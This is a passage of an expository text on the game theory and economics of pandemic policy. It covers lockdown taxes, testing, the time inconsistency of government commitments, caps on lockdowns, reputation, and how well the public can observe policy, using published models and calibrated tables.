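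Without any policy, up to 17.5% of the population is infected at the peak, and between 60% and 80% have caught the disease by day 200. People do reduce their contacts, but not by enough to prevent this. How much they reduce them depends heavily on the payoffs that Hubert and colleagues assume, which they call relatively arbitrary. Halving contacts lowers the population's payoff by 0.005 per day, while fear of the disease lowers it by $0.5\,i^3$ per day, which is only about 0.0027 even at the peak. If the model assumed more fear, people would reduce their contacts further without any policy.

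With the tax, infections stay low during the lockdown. Let $Z$ measure how strongly the tax rises with infections. The population then chooses a transmission rate of

$$\beta = 0.2 - Z\,s\,i.$$

At the strongest setting the computation allows, $Z = 30$, a prevalence of 0.3% is enough to bring $\beta$ down to about 0.11, at which infections stop growing. But few people become immune this way. As the end of the period approaches, the government lets $Z$ fall to zero, contacts return to normal, and in many simulations the epidemic starts again. The timing partly reflects the model's fixed end date, after which infections no longer count. With a 250-day period, the lockdown lasts longer. Because the tax delays the epidemic, its value depends on what the government does in the meantime.

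A government can combine a tax with testing. In the model, the testing level $q$ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower $q$ means more testing. It multiplies transmission by $\sqrt q$, because infected people who test positive isolate, and it multiplies the random shocks by $q$. Cutting $q$ to a quarter halves transmission without anyone else having to stay at home, but testing becomes extremely expensive as $q$ approaches zero. With the best combination of tax and testing, people can live almost normally, and infections are lower than with the tax alone.

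Hubert and colleagues also compute the outcome when the government can dictate everyone's contacts. Its payoff is then −0.249, compared with −0.287 when it has to rely on the tax and testing, a loss of about 15%. The loss arises because a government that can't see contacts has to make the tax depend on infections, which are partly a matter of luck, and compensate people for that uncertainty. If it controlled contacts, it could charge a constant tax.

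However, the population in this model is a single follower that picks one contact rate for everybody. It accounts for the full benefit that fewer contacts bring by lowering prevalence, so nobody free-rides. The government intervenes because it bears costs that the population doesn't, such as crowded hospitals, and not to correct an externality between individuals. The absence of free-riding makes this population similar to the perfectly altruistic one in the small game, where the government gained nothing from leading as long as its goals agreed with the population's.

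People in a large population who each decide for themselves would respond very differently to the same tax, because no one person can noticeably lower prevalence, and with it their own tax bill. If their payoffs depended only on their own contacts, overall prevalence and the tax, they would all go out as usual, however steeply the tax rose with infections. The 15% figure therefore measures the loss from hidden behaviour only for a population that can already act as one, such as a small community or a firm with authority over its staff.

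To influence a crowd, the government has to tie the payment to something about each person, such as their health, as in the model of Aurell and colleagues. But paying people to stay healthy also gives them a reason to hide an illness, and the model doesn't account for this.

### Controlling work but not private life

A government may also understand the problem but lack the means to act on it. Chakrabarti, Krasikov and Lamba (2022), in *Behavioral epidemiology*, model a government that can close workplaces but cannot control people's social lives. Its supply of tests is also fixed to follow the number of people tested in the United States. At the start, it commits to a lockdown and testing policy that lasts until a vaccine arrives, and people then choose how much to socialise. The calculation includes shadow prices for people's expectations, so this government is a full leader.

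Chakrabarti and colleagues fit the model to US data on deaths and positive tests from February 2020 to February 2021. They estimate that people dreaded an infection about as much as losing a year and a half's wages, and that a day without any social life was as bad for them as losing 22% of a day's wage.

Work and social life each account for half of normal transmission. If a share $\lambda$ of economic activity continues and people keep a share $a$ of their social contacts, the reproduction number, before counting immunity and tests, is about

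$$2.05\,\lambda^2 + 2.05\,a^2.$$

In normal life this is 4.1. The strictest lockdown the model permits closes 70% of the economy, which lowers the figure only to 2.2 if people socialise as usual. A government that can use only lockdowns therefore can't stop the epidemic growing at the start, however early it moves or however firmly it commits.

In the optimal policy, the government closes about 40% of the economy for about 14 months, and people give up around half of their social contacts. The formula then gives a reproduction number of 1.25, which testing and immunity lower to about 1. The government can keep much of the economy open because it expects people to be careful in private.

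| Case | Deaths in the model |
|---|---|
| Optimal lockdown | About 350,000 |
| No lockdown | About 750,000 |
| No lockdown, but earlier and better testing | Under 400,000 |
| No voluntary distancing | Almost 800,000 by the end of July 2020 |

The official American count had passed 800,000 when Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote, though it covered a longer period than the model's figure. In the model, earlier and better testing saves almost as many lives as the optimal lockdown while keeping every workplace open. Deaths also fall steeply if the government gains some control over social life, so adding a second policy instrument can help more than using the first one better.

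### Lockdowns that may not last

Phelan and Toda (2021), in *Optimal Epidemic Control in Equilibrium with Imperfect Testing and Enforcement*, consider a government whose lockdown could break down at any time, after which people do as they like. They also assume that only some infected people learn that they are infected. A lockdown applies to everyone else, who have to guess whether they are infected.

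They prove that a government able to enforce a lockdown only for a moment never wants more activity than people choose themselves, or less than half as much. How much it wants to restrict people depends on the number of undiagnosed infections. If tests caught every case, everyone without a diagnosis would be uninfected. Staying at home for a moment would then protect only themselves, and they already take that into account.

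If a government has lasting control and expects no vaccine for a century, it encourages activity until the population reaches herd immunity and then discourages it, much like the government in the model of Schnyder and colleagues. It can let infections rise because it knows it will be able to restrain people later. This policy would be reckless for a government that may lose control next month.

Phelan and Toda use $R_0 = 2.5$, a diagnosis rate of 40% and a vaccine expected in about a year for their numerical results. Prevalence peaks at 6.63% in the population equilibrium, compared with 23.9% if people ignored the disease. The loss to society in this equilibrium is equivalent to a permanent drop in consumption of about 1.8%. The best possible lockdown with perfect enforcement reduces this loss by less than 10%, a smaller improvement than voluntary caution already provides.

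The lockdown achieves so little partly because it doesn't change the behavior of the people who do the most damage. In the main version of the model, people who know they are infected live normally because they no longer fear catching the disease. Better testing can even make things worse, because people who were being cautious stop once they learn they are infected.

Quarantine reverses this. Suppose diagnosed people cut their activity to 40% of normal. With a diagnosis rate of 40%, the reproduction number at the start falls from 2.5 to 1.9. If tests caught every case, it would fall to 1, and there would be hardly any epidemic. Phelan and Toda find large gains from quarantine even with poor testing. They assume quarantine causes no discomfort, so this is a best case, just as normal life for the infected was the worst case. An incentive scheme could aim for something in between by paying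 infected people to stay at home. People with symptoms gain nothing for their own health by isolating, so a payment could change their behaviour more than anyone else's.

### The cost of public funds

The small game shows how quickly waste erodes the benefit of a subsidy. Suppose the government loses a share $w$ of the money it raises, through administration or the damage that taxes do to the economy. The total cost then includes an extra term $w s A$. The leader's best subsidy becomes

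$$s = \frac{(1-2w)(1-g)}{3+4w},$$

which falls to zero when $w$ reaches one half. Long before that, most of the gain has gone. If the government loses 10% of the money, it keeps 56% of the subsidy's benefit. If it loses 25%, it keeps only 18%.

The benefit shrinks so fast because the government pays for all caution, including what people would have taken anyway. At the planner's optimum, people would choose $a_i = X = 1/4$ for their own sake and the subsidy adds another $1/4$, so half of the caution the government pays for is caution people would take without the subsidy.

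The government could instead charge people $s$ per unit of exposure and return the money equally to everyone. The incentive is the same, because one more unit of caution is still worth $s$ to the person who takes it. But at the planner's optimum, exposure is half as large as caution, so the government handles half as much money.

| Share of money lost | Cost with a subsidy for caution | Cost with a charge on exposure |
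|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 10% | 0.260 | 0.256 |
| 25% | 0.269 | 0.264 |
| 50% | 0.273 | 0.273 |

In the last row, the government uses neither payments nor charges, only restrictions. In the rows between, the charge costs less than the payment, and its advantage would be larger if the government kept the revenue and cut other taxes. But the charge is harder to enforce. People will bring proof of a vaccination or a week in quarantine to claim a payment, but the government has to detect a private dinner party itself before it can charge anyone for it.

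## Whether the government will keep its promise

In the small game, the leader announces a restriction of $g = 3/11$ and people take caution of $A = 4/11$. Suppose they have to settle on this caution first, perhaps by cancelling a holiday or postponing a wedding, and the government sets the actual restriction afterwards. Its cost is then

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{11}-g\right)^2 + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{4}{11}\right)^2 + g^2,$$

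and nothing it does can change the middle term. The cost is lowest at $g = 7/22$, where it is 0.269 instead of 0.273. The government gains by tightening the restriction, although its goals are the same as before and it has learned nothing new. Economists call this time inconsistency: a policy that is best to announce is no longer best to carry out once others have acted on it. A selfish government isn't required. The cost includes everything that people bear, so the surprise leaves the average person slightly better off too.

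The gain disappears if people expect the change. Both sides then reach the simultaneous equilibrium, with restriction and caution each at $1/3$ and a cost of 0.278. The freedom to tighten therefore leaves everyone worse off than a binding promise would.

If the government subsidizes caution, the hard promise to keep is the payment rather than the restriction. With a subsidy and a restriction of $1/4$ each, people take caution of $1/2$. The best restriction is then still $1/4$, so the government has no reason to change it. But people took half of that caution for the money, and paying them afterwards doesn't prevent any infections. If the government wastes 10% of the money it raises, it saves 0.0125 by not paying, three times what it gained by tightening in the first case. People who foresee this ignore the subsidy, and the outcome is again $1/3$ for everything.

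A promise to pay is at least easier to put into a contract. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, model a donor who negotiates with a vaccine supplier on behalf of a poor country. By the time they negotiate, the supplier has already spent money on development or factories, so the donor could push the price too low to cover this spending. A supplier who expects that may never invest. An advance market commitment solves the problem by fixing the donor's obligations before the supplier invests. The best design differs markedly between a vaccine in early development and one that is nearly ready.

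### Rules and discretion

Kydland and Prescott gave the general argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which helped earn them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. In one of their examples, society would be best off if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain. But once houses stand there, dams and levees are worth building to protect them. People expect this, so they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams and levees. If the government could commit to leaving the plain unprotected, rational people would live elsewhere. Restrictions in the small game resemble the levees, because people take more risks when they expect the government to protect them.

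Suppose there are two periods, with behaviour $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let $\pi_2$ be the policy in the second. Social welfare is $S$. People choose $x_1$ partly on the basis of the $\pi_2$ they expect. The best policy to announce satisfies

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right] = 0.$$

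A government that waits until the second period to choose its policy leaves out the last product, because $x_1$ is then in the past. Kydland and Prescott call the policy it then chooses consistent. This policy is best only if early behaviour doesn't depend on later policy or if a small change in early behaviour doesn't affect welfare. In the small game, the government gained nothing by moving first in these same two cases.

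Kydland and Prescott's consistent policymaker takes the whole future into account, but nothing makes later policymakers consider how their choices affected decisions people made earlier. Milton Friedman had also argued for fixed rules, but his reason was that governments don't know enough about when and how strongly their policies work. Kydland and Prescott's argument holds even for a government that knows this perfectly.

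They also expect ordinary practice to lead to the consistent policy. If policymakers and the public keep adjusting to each other, policy will most likely converge to it, as the naive government in the small game converged to $1/3$. Sensible corrections can therefore lead to a policy that everyone would have liked to avoid.

### Firms that invest before a lockdown

A restaurant that hopes to reopen next month has to renew its lease and order ingredients now. Christian Moser, an economist at Columbia University, heard about such problems from his local pizza shop (Horwich 2021, *When imposing a pandemic lockdown, promises matter*). In *Pandemic Lockdown*, Moser and Yared (2020) model this problem, and the government's temptation to break its promise arises from what firms do, not from how careful people are.

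Each week, firms first buy inputs $x$ that they can't resell. The government then chooses a lockdown $L$, the share of labour that it prohibits from working. Firms produce and pay wages, and then the disease spreads, more slowly if the lockdown is strict. Inputs and labour are complements, so inputs are worth more to a firm when more of its workers are allowed to work. Firms that expect a stricter lockdown therefore buy fewer inputs, which lowers workers' wages.

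The government cares about the workers' consumption $c$ and about their health. Let $u$ be the utility of consumption, $\delta$ the weight on next week relative to this week, and $V$ the value of the future, which depends on how many people are susceptible, infected, recovered and dead. If the government commits to a lockdown before firms invest, its best choice satisfies

$$u'(c)\left[\frac{\partial c}{\partial L} + \frac{\partial c}{\partial x}\frac{dx}{dL}\right] + \delta\,\frac{dV^c}{dL} = 0.$$

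If it chooses afterwards, the condition is

$$u'(c)\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial L} + \delta\,\frac{dV^n}{dL} = 0.$$

The superscripts distinguish a future with commitment ($c$) from one without ($n$). The missing term is the income that workers lose because firms invested less in expectation of the lockdown. It is negative, so a government that ignores it underestimates the cost of a lockdown.

Moser and Yared's calibration shows how much cheaper. Output is $x^{\alpha}\ell^{1-\alpha}$ times a constant, where $\ell$ is labour and $\alpha = 0.4$, and workers always receive 60% of it. If firms foresee a lockdown that removes 1% of labour, they cut their inputs by 1% too, and workers' consumption falls by 1%. If the inputs are already in the storeroom, consumption falls by only 0.6%. With logarithmic utility, the two conditions become

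$$\frac{1}{1-L} = \delta\,\frac{dV^c}{dL} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-\alpha}{1-L} = \delta\,\frac{dV^n}{dL}.$$

If the right-hand side is 1.25 in both cases, a government with commitment closes 20% of the economy, and one without closes 52%. In this version, firms' past investment doesn't affect the lockdown, so they can't restrain the government by investing more.

Moser and Yared model discretion as a Markov perfect equilibrium. Each week's government considers only the current state of the epidemic and the inputs that firms have bought, and chooses the best policy given how later governments will behave. Earlier promises don't affect its choice. Firms know this and invest accordingly. The paper *Optimal macroprudential policy with preemptive bailouts* (2025), which uses the same concept for bank regulation, describes it as a noncooperative game between current and future planners.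 Today's government can't bind later governments, but it can influence them. For instance, a lockdown that leaves more people susceptible may lead later governments to lock down more.

The government in this model needs to commit to its policy only one week at a time. Inputs last one week, so a firm's decision depends only on that week's lockdown. A government that announced each week's lockdown just before firms invested, and couldn't change it until the next week, would do as well as one that fixed its policy for the whole epidemic. Real firms sign leases for years and train staff for months, so a useful promise has to cover a longer period. But it may not have to cover the whole epidemic, and a required notice period before any new closure could provide some of the benefit. The notice period would also delay closures, and infections in the calibrated model initially grow by a third each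 week if nothing stops them.

### What discretion costs

The simulated epidemic starts with 100 infections among 331 million people, and a vaccine ends all transmission after 52 weeks. Infections last two weeks on average, and the basic reproduction number, $R_0$, is 1.66. A third of transmission happens at work, so closing every workplace would still leave a reproduction number of about 1.1. The government values a life at $11.5 million.

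With commitment, output in the first year is 32.0% lower than it would have been without a pandemic, and with discretion it is 42.1% lower. Output is therefore 14.9% lower with discretion than with commitment (57.9% rather than 68.0% of its level without a pandemic). Lockdown is stricter under discretion in most weeks, and fewer people are infected or die. Discretion is worse in this model only because, at the chosen value of life, the output it loses is worth more than the lives it saves.

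Moser and Yared halve and double several parameters to see what the loss depends on:

| Case | Output loss with commitment | Output loss with discretion | How much lower output is with discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 32.0% | 42.1% | 14.9% |
| Vaccine after 26 weeks | 0.2% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Vaccine after 104 weeks | 52.5% | 55.1% | 5.5% |
| Half the transmission outside work | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
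| Twice the transmission outside work | 23.4% | 27.5% | 5.4% |
| Half the transmission at work | 4.7% | 18.1% | 14.1% |
| Twice the transmission at work | 53.5% | 61.0% | 16.2% |
| Input share $\alpha$ of 0.2 | 30.1% | 38.4% | 11.9% |
| Input share $\alpha$ of 0.8 | 39.2% | 55.0% | 25.9% |
| Half the discount rate | 35.9% | 45.6% | 15.1% |
| Twice the discount rate | 28.2% | 38.8% | 14.7% |

In their figures, the output loss from discretion rises from 4.0% to 14.9% as the vaccine's arrival moves from half a year to a year, then falls to 5.5% if it takes two years. The loss also peaks at intermediate rates of transmission outside work. They conclude that the loss grows when the vaccine takes longer or the disease spreads faster outside work, but this holds only up to a point.

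Discretion probably matters most when the best policy is only slightly better than the alternatives. If the vaccine arrives after 26 weeks, an unchecked epidemic that began with 100 cases has only about 170,000 people infected at that point, so neither government needs to do much. If the vaccine takes two years, both governments close about half the economy in the first year, so discretion can add less to the damage. When transmission outside work doubles, closing every workplace would lower the reproduction number only from 2.8 to 2.2, and both governments rely less on lockdowns.

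The abstract also wrongly states that the loss is greater for higher discount rates, as does the abstract of the journal version, Moser and Yared (2022). In the main text of the working paper, the loss is greater for lower discount rates, which agrees with the figures above. A government that values the future more gains more from preventing infections, so it is more tempted to extend a lockdown. The effect is tiny in any case.

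The size of the baseline loss, 14.9%, calls for more caution and is best read as illustrative, which is how Moser and Yared describe the exercise. They assume that 5.8% of infected people die, a figure from American data on the spring of 2020, when testing missed many mild cases. Li, Nakata and colleagues (2026), in *Lockdown Policy Rules with a Hospital Capacity Constraint*, use parameters for Tokyo that imply 0.34%, a seventeenth of that. A less deadly disease would justify less lockdown under either regime, but Moser and Yared don't vary the death rate. Their test with a lower value of life is also weaker than it sounds, because it halves only one parameter. A week of life in their model is worth that parameter plus the logarithm of consumption, so under their calibration the total falls by only a fifth.

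### Limiting future lockdowns

A government could solve the problem by committing to the best lockdown for every possible state of the epidemic, but Moser and Yared prove that committing to an upper limit is enough, as it was in the small game. The limit in each state is the lockdown that a government able to commit to its policy would choose. In the equilibrium they construct, the government sets the lockdown at that limit.

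No lower limit is necessary, because the government isn't tempted to be too lenient in this model. If it gained by surprising firms with a looser lockdown, it would have gained even more by announcing that lockdown in advance, since firms would have invested more. The original lockdown then couldn't have been the best one to commit to. The proof shows that the good outcome is an equilibrium under the cap, but not that it is the only one.

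If a cap depends on the epidemic, somebody has to measure the epidemic, and some relevant information is hard to write into a law. Everyone may agree that a new variant looks dangerous or that vaccine trials are going badly, but no court could verify the exact degree. Moser and Yared show that a cap that doesn't depend on such news still helps if it is loose enough. They consider a cap slightly below the strictest lockdown that a government with discretion would ever impose. It binds only when the news is at its worst, and even then a government with commitment would have chosen a less strict lockdown. The cap therefore prevents only lockdowns that are too strict.

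The simple version of the calibrated model, in which each extra unit of lockdown brings the same health benefit, shows how tight such a cap might be. Suppose the news is equally likely to be good, middling or bad.

| News | Health benefit | Lockdown with commitment | Lockdown with discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0% | 40% |
| Middling | 1.25 | 20% | 52% |
| Bad | 1.5 | 33% | 60% |

A lockdown cap of 55% binds only after bad news and achieves 13% of the gain from full commitment. A cap of 33% achieves 74% and never rules out a lockdown that a government with commitment would want. The best single cap is 20%, which achieves 88%. It is too low after bad news, but this does less harm than the excessive lockdowns it prevents after good or middling news. A legislature that chose this cap would know that it might later regret the choice, and that a later government would have a sound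 argument for an exception.

Two American states offer examples of such limits. In New York, Governor Andrew Cuomo imposed a stay-at-home order in March 2020 that was supposed to end on 19 April, but he extended it to 29 April and then to 15 May. At that point he kept several restrictions but used seven metrics to set when they would end, which resembles a rule that depends on the state of the epidemic. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis announced in September 2020 that restaurants could operate at 50% of capacity or more, whatever local governments decided. This capped how strict local restrictions on restaurants could be, regardless of the state of the epidemic.

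Florida's limit removed discretion from cities and counties, but the governor who issued it kept his own. Horwich points out that his political base and past actions made a reversal unlikely. If so, restaurant owners learned little about the governor from the order that they couldn't already guess, though it did protect them from restrictions by their mayors. New York's metrics allowed policy to change with the course of the disease, but the governor who issued them had just moved his own deadline twice. Moser and Yared use both states as examples of rules but don't estimate whether either rule led firms to invest more.

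A rule that reacts to the epidemic also needs the right thresholds. Li, Nakata and colleagues simulate a city the size of Tokyo that locks down when the number of patients in intensive care reaches a trigger and reopens when it drops below 30. Economic activity falls by 30% during a lockdown. They assume that the government follows the rule, and they don't model any temptation to break it or any response by the public.

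Without a vaccine, a trigger of 3,600 patients leads to one lockdown and a trigger of 1,000 leads to two. The higher trigger results in fewer deaths and less lost output, although across the full range of triggers, fewer deaths usually come with more lost output. If vaccination starts after ten weeks, a lower trigger can instead reduce both deaths and lost output. A government that committed to a trigger before it knew about the vaccine could therefore be stuck with one that leads to more deaths and more lost output than necessary. A rule can allow for a vaccine fairly easily, for example with a second trigger that applies once regulators have approved a vaccine.

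### Who owns the firms

Moser and Yared's result depends on workers and firm owners being different people, and on the government giving weight to workers' income but not to owners'. If the workers owned the firms, the commitment problem would disappear.

Suppose again that a lockdown removes 1% of labour. If firms have already bought their inputs, output falls by 0.6%. If firms foresee the lockdown, output falls by 1%, but they save inputs worth 0.4% of output. The net loss to society is 0.6% in both cases, so a government that counted everyone's income equally would choose the same lockdown before and after firms invest. The government in the model chooses differently because it ignores the owners, who bear part of the loss once they have paid for the inputs.

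Many governments spent heavily to support businesses during COVID-19, so they evidently gave owners some weight. Giving owners more weight reduces the bias towards strict lockdowns. Support for firms could also encourage investment directly. Moser and Yared leave open how monetary and fiscal policy would interact with the government's lack of commitment.

Whether inputs complement labour matters less. Some investments, such as self-service checkouts, replace workers. Firms buy more of these when they expect a lockdown, which lowers the wage of the remaining workers. The missing term is still negative, because workers again lose income through a change in investment that the government ignores. The term contains the interaction between inputs and labour twice, so the sign of that interaction cancels. Substitution therefore isn't enough by itself to make a government with discretion too lenient.

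In the small game, the government counts everybody's costs, and its bias towards strictness comes from crowding out instead.

### Promises to be strict

A government that cannot commit is too lenient when expecting strict rules would lead people to do more of something they do too little of. Suppose it announces that from next month, only vaccinated people may enter restaurants. If people believe this, many get vaccinated now. But when the rule is due to take effect, people have already chosen whether to get vaccinated, and enforcing it would lose restaurants customers. If turning away unvaccinated people would prevent few infections, the government will want to drop the rule. People who foresee this have less reason to get vaccinated. A law that set a minimum level of enforcement would help in this case, but a cap would make the problem worse.

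Politics can also make a government too lenient. Moser and Yared assume that the government maximises long-run social welfare, but they note that a real one may give too much weight to immediate economic gains, for example because it answers to voters. This would offset the bias towards excessive lockdowns in their model. If the two biases roughly cancel out, a cap on lockdowns could make policy worse by removing only the bias towards strictness. Before adopting a cap, a legislature would need to know which bias is larger in its own government.

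In March 2020, Marginal Revolution's *“Herd immunity,” time consistency, and the epidemic yoyo* raised a simpler worry, that governments would keep switching between strict and loose policies because they would find no policy tolerable for long. A country could then suffer a large economic loss without stopping the virus. The blog post offers no model, and the problem can arise outside the kind of model Kydland and Prescott describe, since a government might have underestimated how unpleasant its plan would be. But the damage is similar if people expect the switch. Someone who thinks the government will abandon a lockdown after a month has less reason to endure it, because she will probably catch the disease anyway.

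### What reputation can replace

If a government breaks a promise, people may not believe the next one. Chari and Kehoe (1990), in *Sustainable Plans*, work out when this is enough to make the government keep its promises. In their model, households decide how much to save, and the government then taxes savings and wages. If it could commit, it would tax savings just lightly enough that people still saved. But once they have saved, it would like to take all their savings, because this raises money without discouraging anyone from working. Households that expect this save nothing, so the government has to tax wages more.

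That bad outcome is an equilibrium, but there can be better ones when the same situation repeats without end. Suppose households trust the government as long as it has kept its promises, and save nothing from then on if it ever breaks one. Each household would stop saving out of self-interest, without coordinating with the others, because it would expect the government to take its savings. The government keeps its word if what it would lose in all later periods outweighs what it could gain today.

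Now suppose that the government and the public play the small game every month. A broken promise saves the government 0.0041 once. If people then never trust it again, it loses 0.0051 in every later month, the difference between the simultaneous and the Stackelberg equilibrium. With $\delta$ as the weight on next month relative to this one, it keeps its promise if

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\times 0.0051 \;\ge\; 0.0041,$$

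which holds if $\delta$ is at least 0.45. If there is a 10% chance each month that the epidemic ends, $\delta$ is about 0.9, and reputation works as well as a law.

This result depends on nobody knowing when the epidemic will end. If a vaccine will certainly arrive in twelve months, the government has no reputation to protect in the last month, so it tightens. People know it will tighten then whatever happens in month eleven, so it has nothing to protect in that month either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Chari and Kehoe likewise find that only the bad equilibrium remains when the horizon is finite. For the same reason, reputation couldn't help the government in Moser and Yared's simulation, where everyone knows that the vaccine will come in week 52 and that no other epidemic will follow.

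Concern for the next epidemic is also not enough to ensure that a government keeps its promise. If the government discounts the future at 3% a year and expects an epidemic every thirty years, with one promise in each, the discount factor $\delta$ between promises is only about 0.41. The politicians who break the promise will also have left office long before the next epidemic. Governments may have a stronger reason to keep their promises about lockdowns because they also make promises about taxes, pensions and much else, and people could take a broken promise about lockdowns as a sign of how the government will treat those.

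Moser and Yared use a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which behavior depends only on the current state, so reputation can't play a role. *Optimal macroprudential policy with preemptive bailouts* notes that such policies are generally inferior to the sustainable policies Chari and Kehoe study, which can depend on the past. For an epidemic without a known end date, Moser and Yared's approach may therefore overstate the harm from a lack of formal commitment. But reputation doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In Chari and Kehoe's numerical example, the government can keep the best promise when $\delta$ is as low as 0.1, but once $\delta$ exceeds 0.48, every level of welfare between the worst and the best is also possible, and which one occurs depends on what people expect.

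People may also be unsure what kind of government they have. Suppose a restaurant owner thinks there is a 50% chance that the governor takes deadlines seriously. A serious governor extends a lockdown only if the news is bad, which happens one time in five, and the other kind extends it four times in five. After one extension, the owner's belief that the governor is serious drops from 50% to 20%, and after a second it drops to 6%. Moser and Yared conjecture that extensions would make firms increasingly pessimistic and reduce investment further. Moser told Horwich that after repeated breaches a policy becomes "void of any content". A serious governor who happens to get bad news twice loses just as much trust. This is a reason to announce conditions for reopening instead of dates, because people have no reason to trust a governor less for an extension that follows from published conditions.

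Distrust can do damage even when the government has no reason to break its word. In the model in Fukuda (2022), *Self-fulfilling Lockdowns in a Simple SIR-Macro Model*, the government has to keep infections below a threshold, and it could do so without a lockdown. But if people expect a lockdown, they go out and spend more beforehand, which raises infections and makes the lockdown necessary. Fukuda suggests that the right announcement might rule out such expectations. The announcement would not need legal force, because if people believe there will be no lockdown, the government has no reason to impose one.

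## What people see and believe: evidence from COVID-19

Fukuda's announcement, like any policy a leader commits to, changes behaviour only if people notice it and believe it. People can notice a policy without believing it. In Italy in March 2020, most people knew the official end date of the lockdown, but almost nobody expected the government to keep to it.

### A slightly blurred view of the leader

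Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a tiny chance of the follower misreading the leader's choice can eliminate the leader's advantage. The payoffs below come from his example, as Turocy (2016) sets it out in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. The leader's payoff comes first in each pair.

| Leader's choice | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
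|---|---|---|
| S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader picks C, because C gives it one more than S whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is also C, and both get 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice before making her own, she does best by copying it, which gives her 2 instead of 1 after S and 4 instead of 3 after C. The leader then chooses S and gets 5 instead of 4.

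Suppose the follower now sees the leader's true choice 99% of the time and the wrong one 1% of the time. If she is certain that the leader will choose S, she treats any sighting of C as an error and chooses S anyway. But a leader who knows this can switch to C and collect 6, so her certainty would be misplaced. If she is certain of C, she chooses C whatever she sees, and the leader can do no better than choose C. In both cases she ignores what she sees, however accurate it is, because she is already certain of the leader's choice. Both players choosing C is therefore the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and it is also the outcome of the simultaneous game.

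Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out random choices. Suppose the leader chooses S with probability $\sigma$, and the follower sees the truth with probability $p$. With these payoffs, a follower who sees C is indifferent between her two options if a real C and a misread S are equally likely:

$$\sigma(1-p) = (1-\sigma)\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sigma = p.$$

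At 99% accuracy, the leader chooses S 99% of the time. Because it occasionally chooses C, the follower has reason to think that a C she observes may be real. She always responds with S when she sees S, and she responds with C about half the time when she sees C, which is just enough to stop the leader from preferring C. The leader's average payoff is 4.99, almost as good as with perfect observation.

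| Accuracy of observation | How often the leader chooses S | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5 |
| 99% | 99% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 4.88 |
| 75% | 75% | 4.50 |
| Just under 75% | Never | 4 |

Above 75%, there is a third equilibrium, in which the leader rarely chooses S and earns little more than 4. Van Damme and Hurkens combine two existing theories of how players settle on one equilibrium among several, and the combined theory selects the equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the question to many players and find that, except for unusual payoffs, at least one sequential outcome still approximately holds when there is a little noise.

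Governments don't decide on lockdowns by lottery, but uncertainty about a government's aims can make people respond to what they see, just as randomising would. Suppose the follower thinks there is a 2% chance that the leader always chooses C, perhaps for political reasons, and expects any other leader to choose S. If her observation is 99% accurate and she sees C, the chance that the leader really chose C is about two thirds, so she chooses C too. She therefore copies whatever she sees, and an ordinary leader chooses S without randomising. Bagwell's argument holds only if the public is almost sure what its government will do, and few people are that sure in a new epidemic.

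Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the argument on economics students in Berlin, with similar payoffs and 20 leaders in each version of the game. With 1% noise, 13 leaders chose the Stackelberg action in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. Play moved towards the Stackelberg outcome as people gained experience, although a government facing a new disease is more like a leader in the first round than one in the fifth. Departures from the Stackelberg outcome came mostly from the leaders. Even in the first round with 10% noise, 16 of the 20 followers acted on the signal they received.

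People may also have to make an effort to find out what the policy is. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that if observing the leader takes even a little effort, payoffs are the same as if nobody could observe the leader at all. A follower who is sure of the policy won't bother to check it, so the leader can depart from it unnoticed. The leader's advantage from moving first returns if followers are not fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) shows that it can also survive if followers choose how much effort to put into getting a precise signal and players may randomise.

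### Unclear rules and patchy enforcement

In public health, noise often comes from several authorities speaking at once. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* notes that Utah had no mandatory state lockdown in spring 2020, but Salt Lake City did. A Salt Lake City resident who followed only the state's announcements would have misunderstood the rules that applied to her.

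Suppose that in the small game only a share $\theta$ of people see the restriction the government actually sets. The rest choose their caution according to the restriction they expect, and in equilibrium they expect the right one. The leader's best restriction is then

$$g = \frac{2+\theta}{6+5\theta},$$

which is $3/11$ if everybody is watching and $1/3$ if nobody is. If half the public is watching, the leader keeps 88% of its advantage over simultaneous play. If a tenth is watching, it keeps 31%. The advantage shrinks gradually here because some people see the policy clearly, whereas in Bagwell's game the only follower has a blurred view and disregards it.

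Enforcement adds another kind of doubt, because people can know a rule and still not expect others to keep it. In the Italian region of Lazio, the official minimum distance in public was one metre from June 2021 to February 2022. *Risk, sanctions and norm change* reports that survey respondents consistently thought others approved of a distance of 104 to 112 centimetres in a supermarket queue. The distance they expected others to keep fell from 103 centimetres to 92 by mid-November, when deaths were already rising again. Their expectations about whether anyone would object to a breach changed even more, so the policy people experienced changed under the same published rule.

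Households may also take a lockdown order as a sign that the outbreak is severe, and become more careful. The small game leaves this effect out because everybody in it already knows the risk. In a real epidemic, this added fear may offset some of the crowding out, and a study of how people reacted to the order will usually capture both effects.

### Who stayed at home first

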